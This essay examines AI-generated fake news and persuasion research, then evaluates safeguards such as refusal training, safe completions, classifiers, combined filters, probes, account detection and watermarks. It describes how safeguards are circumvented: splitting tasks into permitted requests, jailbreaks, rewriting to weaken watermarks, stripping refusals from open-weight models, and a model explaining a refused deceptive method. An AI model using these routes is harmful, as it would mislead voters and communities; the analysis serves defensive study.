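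These were ideal conditions for a correction, since it came immediately, addressed everything the person had just read and included an admission that the source had lied. Readers of a fake news site seldom get any of this. Because of the corrections, the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, but leaving people misinformed to find out would have been hard to justify.

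In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theories reduced the share of people willing to post in favour of them by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for the theories raised it by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. That caution could be an important limit on fake news, which spreads when readers pass it on.

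### News articles instead of conversations

Unlike a news article, a chatbot can answer a reader's doubts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared conversations with single messages written by the same models. Conversations moved British participants' political opinions 41% more than messages did for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so a message had 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

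*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared six short articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns with new ones that OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote on the same subjects. The researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with each article's main point, and three other propaganda articles as models of style. They needed no jailbreak, because GPT-3 predates chat assistants and their refusals. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the main point, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

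GPT-3 therefore had 83% of the effect of the human propagandists, and a little human help closed most of the gap. Two of its 18 articles failed to make the intended point. When Goldstein and colleagues left those out, agreement rose to 45.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the figure for the originals. With better-written prompts and the best of three articles on each subject, agreement reached 52.7%. That last figure overstates what a propagandist could expect, because they chose the best articles by their survey results, and a propagandist would have to guess which ones would work best.

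If a jailbreak makes a few more fake news articles incoherent or off-topic, someone can read the articles and throw out the bad ones. This works much less well for a bomb recipe, because a reader who could spot the mistakes would have little need for the recipe.

DC Weekly was a propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other sites almost word for word, and then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 of its articles published before and after the change. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even compared with the site's busier months.

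The rewritten articles were about as convincing as the copied ones. Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten copied from human writers and ten rewritten by AI. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main points, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. This comparison shows only that switching to AI did no detectable harm to quality. Notes the model left in some articles show that the operators asked for a particular slant, such as a cynical tone about NATO, and these requests seem to have been permitted tasks.

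Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a wider range of topics after the change, but part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They measured how mixed the topics were within each article and averaged the results. That average would rise if articles became more mixed, even if the site as a whole covered the same topics. Better evidence is that the site began to draw on Fox News and Russian state media, having earlier relied on a few highly partisan websites.

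### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Participants in these experiments read or discussed whatever the researchers gave them, but outside a study most people would scroll past it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to measure the difference this makes by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

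The hidden arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, over the eight weeks. The one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

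The result doesn't show that hidden persuasion is weak in itself, because the open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the hidden arguments could appear only when the user raised it. Few people chat about economic policy every day. Someone who asks a chatbot directly whether the library has been sold will get a false answer entirely about the library. Still, a reader who comes across a slanted article on a website is probably closer to the eight-week group than to the people in Goldstein and colleagues' survey.

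Other recent studies have found large effects when people pay attention. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on both people's actions and their opinions. There is now little doubt that models can persuade people who are willing to listen, but fake news has to reach such people first.

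### Supply, demand and reach

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because the average internet user read very few false stories, even though they were already cheap to make and easy to find. Most of the readers were a small, very active group with strong partisan views or little trust in institutions, who already had as much misinformation as they wanted. More of it would mostly go unread because people have limited attention.

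Simon and colleagues made a similar argument about quality. Propagandists could already make their work look more professional, and most people never saw that work, so they wouldn't notice an improvement. AI can also improve reliable news, which is much more common. They therefore estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. For messages tailored to individuals, the main cost was reaching people, and AI did little to lower it.

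Later evidence supports much of this. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The model writes its arguments for almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 must be the cost of reaching people, which is why the total falls by only a quarter to a half.

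The sceptics have since conceded some points on quality but not on reach. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, July 2025) argued that AI's predicted effects on the 2024 elections had not materialised and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, September 2026) accepts that AI persuasion is real and admits that the results would have seemed doubtful five years earlier. Simon now calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. The 2023 argument about tailored messages has held up well. According to Simon, the study that compared conversations with single messages found that models persuaded more when they included more facts, while adapting the message to the person made little difference.

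Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reached a similar view in November. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had found that models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but Tadepalli found no evidence of such persuasion in the real world. This lack of evidence is a fair challenge to anyone who expects disaster, but it is weaker as proof of safety, because influence operations try to stay hidden and nobody can easily tell which of a voter's opinions came from a fake article.

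The best reply to the sceptics is that cheap text can help with distribution. Before language models, a large operation needed a large staff. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency used a team of 400 people for its campaign around the 2016 US election, producing almost 1,000 items a week at its height. Goldstein and colleagues point out that propagandists who save money on writing can spend it on fake accounts and websites that look credible.

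DC Weekly shows another way that a large supply of articles can help a propagandist. Its operators probably didn't need anyone to read most of the thousands of rewritten articles, because these made the site look like a working newspaper and so helped disguise more than a dozen invented stories. One of the invented stories claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The site had planted false stories before it adopted AI, so this doesn't prove that AI made them spread. But it does show that articles can be useful even if nobody reads them, which an argument based only on readers' demand would miss.

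Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more damage elsewhere. Their argument also seems to fit national rumours better than local ones. They wrote that the details of a false story matter less than the broad narrative it supports, so a reader who distrusts vaccines or politicians can always find another story that supports the same view. But a resident of Brackwater who wants to know what is happening to the library may find only one article about it. If the old newspaper has closed, people may look first at the site that has taken its name.

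## What each safeguard can catch

Several safeguards could keep the Brackwater resident's fake story about the library being for sale from reaching or misleading a neighbour. The model can refuse to write the story, a filter can block the request or the answer, the developer can close the resident's account, and a label can show the neighbour that a machine wrote the text. These safeguards use different information, so one may catch a story that another misses.

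### Refusals and safe completions

When a conversation makes a harmful purpose clear, refusal training works well and rarely blocks honest users. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model, without any outer safeguards, declined 299 of 300 harmful election requests and granted all 300 legitimate ones.

Fable 5.1 avoided giving harmful help 94.7% of the time on a wider set of harmful requests, which covered seven languages and 16 policy areas. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer website, the figure rose to 99.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%. That improvement depends on the website's prompt, and a customer who connects other software to the model can supply a different prompt or none.

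OpenAI changed its safety training method with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using an example from an earlier model, o3. The researchers asked o3 in two ways for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the request began by asking how to light the material from a distance. o3 had been trained to judge the user's purpose from the wording, which was a poor guide to what the answer would contain.

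Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests an alternative. Training then rewards each answer by this rule:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose someone openly asks for a false report that the council has sold the library. If the model writes it, helpfulness might be 1 and safety 0, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, so the reward is 0.1. An offer to write up what the council has actually announced might get a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favors the most useful answer that stays within the rules. The scores cover only the final answer, so a false story in the model's hidden reasoning would not lower the reward.

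Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's purpose was unclear and 10 when it was malicious. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's answer more helpful in 30%. Automatic grading showed a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests about crime, but the additional failures were probably minor.

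Yuan and colleagues report separate results for crime, sexual content, hate and private information, but not for disinformation. The best evidence about fake news is therefore JailNewsBench, where GPT-5, which had this training, carried out about half of the plain requests. Some of those answers may have been safe completions, which the test doesn't count as refusals, but their harmfulness scores were too high for most of them to have been harmless substitutes.

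Leaving out details is a better safeguard against helping with crime than against fake news. A model can explain in general how thieves steal cars without giving the step that a thief needs, but a false report misleads people through its main claim, so leaving out details helps less. Sometimes a model can still leave out the misleading part and write the rest. When a tester asked Fable 5.1 for a scene in a novel where someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places, it wrote the scene but withheld the words of the call, because they would work just as well on real voters.

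When the four notes about the library are true, there is nothing to withhold. The finished item is accurate and useful, so it would earn the full reward.

### Simulated influence operations

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time, and Opus 4.7 94% of the time, in simulated influence operations that unfolded over several messages. The simulated users followed the step-by-step tactics of people who run such operations, including fake personas, invented content and deceptive amplification.

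The September system card explains how Anthropic builds such tests. A policy expert describes an imaginary user's personality, goals and tactics, and another Claude model writes messages as that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. The model playing the user may be less inventive than a determined person, so the real failure rate could be higher than 6% or 10%.

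Anthropic has since replaced its earlier influence operations test with a harder one. It has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and some requests look like ordinary work, such as editing copy, classifying posts or debugging code. Partial help now counts as a failure. This test is closer to permitted tasks than any other described here, but its simulated users gradually reveal that they mean to deceive, which the bus company's consultant would have no reason to do.

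Reviewers found that Fable 5.1 would help with the legitimate messages of a social media campaign but declined to write the posting schedule and invented account histories that would have disguised who was behind it. It also sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted. In one election test, it kept refusing to make a list of supporters with false identities but described how someone could make one, so the refusal was only partly successful.

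In April, Anthropic tested whether models could run a whole influence campaign without a person directing each step. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks.

### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is software, separate from the model, that can stop an exchange even when the model would continue. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one from written rules that list what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules allow high-school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A model writes thousands of requests and answers that fit each rule, and other software translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreaks. The filter learns from these examples.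 It checks the request, then scores the answer token by token and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

The filters for chemical weapons blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in their training data. Without the filters, the model refused 14%. The filters also raised the refusal rate for users' ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

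An answer can look harmless to a filter that can't see the request, for example if the user has asked the model to use code words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had the filter examine the answer together with the conversation that produced it. To save money, a linear probe first checks the model's activations, which the computer has to calculate anyway. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a larger filter, and the system then combines the two scores:

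final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break this system, testers found one serious weakness. No jailbreak obtained detailed answers to all eight test questions. When Anthropic ran the system alongside its normal service in December 2025, it would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the older design. Most of that improvement did not come from the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% for an updated version of the older one. The clearer gain is that the new system costs only 3.5% as much as the older design.

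Both papers are about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both define a serious failure as a method that works on most of a set of questions. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how likely someone is to get a single fake article.

Anthropic's strongest filters still focus on dangers other than fake news. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions. Requests on some topics went to an older model instead. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, Fable's strong safeguards cover cybersecurity and biology, so a request for a false story about a council would probably not trigger them. Anthropic uses other classifiers to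 look for breaches of its election rules, but it has not published their error rates alongside its test results.

A developer could write rules for fake news and train a filter on them in the same way. The filter should catch many plain requests, since they openly ask for something false. But it would have trouble because violations are rare. In Anthropic's sample of 250,000 conversations, about five broke its election rules. A filter that caught all of those and wrongly blocked 0.05% of the rest would also stop about 125 innocent conversations, or 25 for each one that broke the rules. That many wrongful blocks may be acceptable to prevent a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent a misleading article about buses.

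Safeguards would mostly let permitted tasks through, and tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards suggest why. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, reported 11 possible failures. In ten of them, the testers had split the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without telling the model their goal. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. Four of the ten attempts eventually produced a working attack, each with help from a second, weaker model. Disinformation is easier to finish by hand than a computer attack, so a deceiver wouldn't need the second model.

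### Several filters together

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defences against 19 jailbreak methods. Some check the request before the model receives it, some reword the request or add a safety reminder, and others check the answer. No single defence was best in every case, but combinations did much better than the same defences used alone.

They measured how far each defence lowered the attack success rate:

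reduction = (rate before − rate after) ÷ rate before

One small filter on requests reduced successful attacks by 54.0% on average, and a larger one by 70.1%. When either could block a request, the reduction was 82.3%. If the filters' mistakes were unrelated, we would expect about 86%, because 46% of the successful attacks would get past the small filter and the larger one would miss 30% of those. The filters therefore miss the same attacks slightly more often than they would by chance.

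Luo and Han recommend three combinations, for users who care most about security, answer quality or computer memory. These reduced the attack success rate by 87% to 97% on two older models and by 85% to 100% on two newer small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The test for wrongful refusals used 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Without the defences, neither of the newer models rejected any of them. With the defences, between 3 and 20 were blocked (1.2% to 8.0%). One of these was about a fictional character's credit card details, which a novelist might ask about. The lightest combination of defences blocked only three harmless prompts and still stopped most attacks, so strong protection doesn't have to mean many wrongful refusals.

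These results apply only to jailbreaks in a single message, because Luo and Han left out conversations that build up to a jailbreak gradually. They also averaged their results over many kinds of harm. Combining filters doesn't help if they all lack the same fact, so ten filters with no information about the library roof would all pass the four notes.

### Whether a model recognises its own fake news

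Perhaps a model could check its own articles for falsehood before handing them over. In their self-detection test, Kaneko and colleagues had each model classify its own fake articles, and the real ones behind them, as fake or factual. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 100 fake and 100 real articles, and a model flags 90 as fake, of which 60 are. Precision is 60 ÷ 90, or 67%, and recall is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. F1 is about 63 out of 100. A model can't get a high F1 by flagging only the most obvious fakes, because its recall would be low.

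DeepSeek-70B had an F1 score of 62.0, and GPT-5, the best of the nine models, scored 68.2. Kaneko and colleagues give 50 as the score for guessing. But if F1 covers only the fake articles, as in the example, a model that called every article fake without reading any would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, and its score of 66.7 would be higher than DeepSeek-70B's.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on the models' activations, averaged over each article. The probe scored 82.6 for DeepSeek-70B, and it beat the model's own answers for all six open-weight models. They could not try it on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 or Claude 4 because only the developers can examine those models' activations.

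This result may overstate how well the models recognise falsehood. All the fake articles came from a model and all the real ones came from news organisations, so a probe could score well by telling machine writing from human writing. A fairer test would include true articles written by the same model. The test set was also half fake articles, a far higher share than a filter would process in ordinary use.

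A reliable probe would be attractive because it takes very little computation to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate filter. But even a perfect probe would detect only falsehood, not intent to deceive. It would flag the satirist's submarine story, a newspaper front page invented for a novel and a fact-checker's faithful translation of propaganda.

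A user can also deceive people with an item that a perfect probe would pass as true. For the same reason, telling a model to be accurate in Costello and colleagues' experiments weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories but did not remove their effect.

### Accounts and shared evidence

Account-level detection is the developer's best chance of catching misuse made up of permitted tasks, because a series of tasks can reveal a purpose that no single one does. It also works when a user has got the model to comply with a jailbreak or a plain request.

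Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for suspicious activity and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from influence operations to fraud. In each case, the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies.

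Sharing information matters because a developer can close only the accounts on its own service. If it shares the addresses of fake news sites or the names of fake social media accounts, a platform can remove the articles and a rival developer can look for the same customer. Not every company makes the same commitments. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans for limiting election harms and that Google's elections page mentioned generative AI. No other major platform had yet commented publicly on generative AI in that year's elections.

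Detection usually comes late, though. By then an operator may have hundreds of false stories, as the one in Bangladesh did. An operator may also return after being exposed, as "Stop News" did. Someone who wants only one article about one library leaves no pattern to detect.

The drawback for honest users is that software, and sometimes an investigator, examines what they write. A mistake can also harm them more than a wrongful refusal would, because they may lose their account and everything in it. As a milder measure, Luo and Han mention that a provider may apply stricter filters to accounts it has repeatedly flagged, which limits the harm of a mistaken suspicion.

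### Labels and provenance marks

A label can show readers or platforms that AI produced a text, but it doesn't stop the text from spreading. Some labels are visible, like the small one that Copilot added to its fake *Tagesschau* graphics. Others are provenance marks, which record where a file came from or hide a signal in the content itself.

In text, the signal can be a statistical pattern in the choice of words. As the model writes, software uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. About half the words in ordinary text come from the favoured half. In 200 words, that is about 100, with a standard deviation of 7. If 140 come from the favoured half, the excess is nearly six standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. In the eighty-word item about the library, the same 70% share would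 be 56 words instead of 40, an excess of only 3.6 standard deviations, so short texts are harder to identify. Rewriting the text or having another model translate it also weakens the signal.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The Act makes an exception for systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the material they are given or its meaning. An accurate translation of the Danish article about buses might well qualify for this exception. The 2026 amendment to the Act kept the marking requirement but gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to comply.

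The same article requires organisations and professionals who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, as when a newspaper uses AI for drafts and checks them properly. If Brackwater were in the EU, the consultant might try to claim this exemption too, having read the item before publishing it, although Ellen Marsh could not take editorial responsibility for it. The resident with the grudge might fall outside the disclosure rule because it doesn't cover personal, non-professional use.

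Readers can't tell from a label whether a text is true, even if the label survives. An honest translation and the consultant's slanted version could carry the same label. If deceptive texts lead readers to distrust everything with a label, honest translators will lose their trust too.

### Models on private computers

Almost none of these safeguards restrict someone who has copied an open-weight model. Refusal training and safe completions come with the download, but the user can remove them. Filters and system prompts are part of the developer's service, so the copy lacks them unless the user installs them. The developer has no account to close and no record of the conversations. A statistical watermark usually depends on the software that picks the words, which the user also controls.

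JailNewsBench shows that running open-weight models on one's own hardware is ordinary. Kaneko and colleagues ran all six of the open-weight models they tested on four of their own graphics processors. The models' developers could not have monitored a propagandist with the same equipment any better than they could monitor this legitimate research.

A licence may still forbid deception, and publishers still have to follow the law, but somebody has to discover a breach before either can be enforced. An honest company that runs an open-weight model can add filters like those Luo and Han tested, but a deceiver can leave them out. That leaves social media platforms, web hosts, journalists and readers to act after publication, and none of them needs to know which model wrote the text.

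The table compares the safeguards when the developer controls the model. Where no published test covers fake news, the entries are judgements based on how the safeguard works.

| Safeguard | What it examines | Jailbreak | Plain request | Permitted task | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation | Stops some | Stops many if the wording reveals the purpose | Only if the user reveals the deception | Very few wrongful refusals in Anthropic's tests |
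| Safe completions | The answer, in light of the request | May limit the harm | May limit the harm, but GPT-5 still wrote many false stories | No, if the text is accurate | Some answers leave out details |
| Constitutional classifiers | The request and answer together | Strong for weapons, untested for fake news | Could work with rules for fake news | Rarely | About 0.05% of queries refused in the 2026 version |
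| Combined filters | A single request and its answer | 85% to 100% fewer successes on two newer models | Could stop openly false requests | Rarely | 1.2% to 8.0% of borderline harmless prompts blocked |
| Probe for falsehood | The model's activations | Possibly | Possibly | Only if the text is false | Could block fiction, satire and faithful translations |
| Account-level detection | Many conversations | Yes, often after publication | Yes, often after publication | Yes, if the work forms a pattern | Less privacy and a risk of wrongful bans |
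| Labels and provenance marks | The finished text or image | Can inform readers if the mark survives | Can inform readers if the mark survives | The same, but the EU duty exempts some editing | Honest work may carry the same mark |
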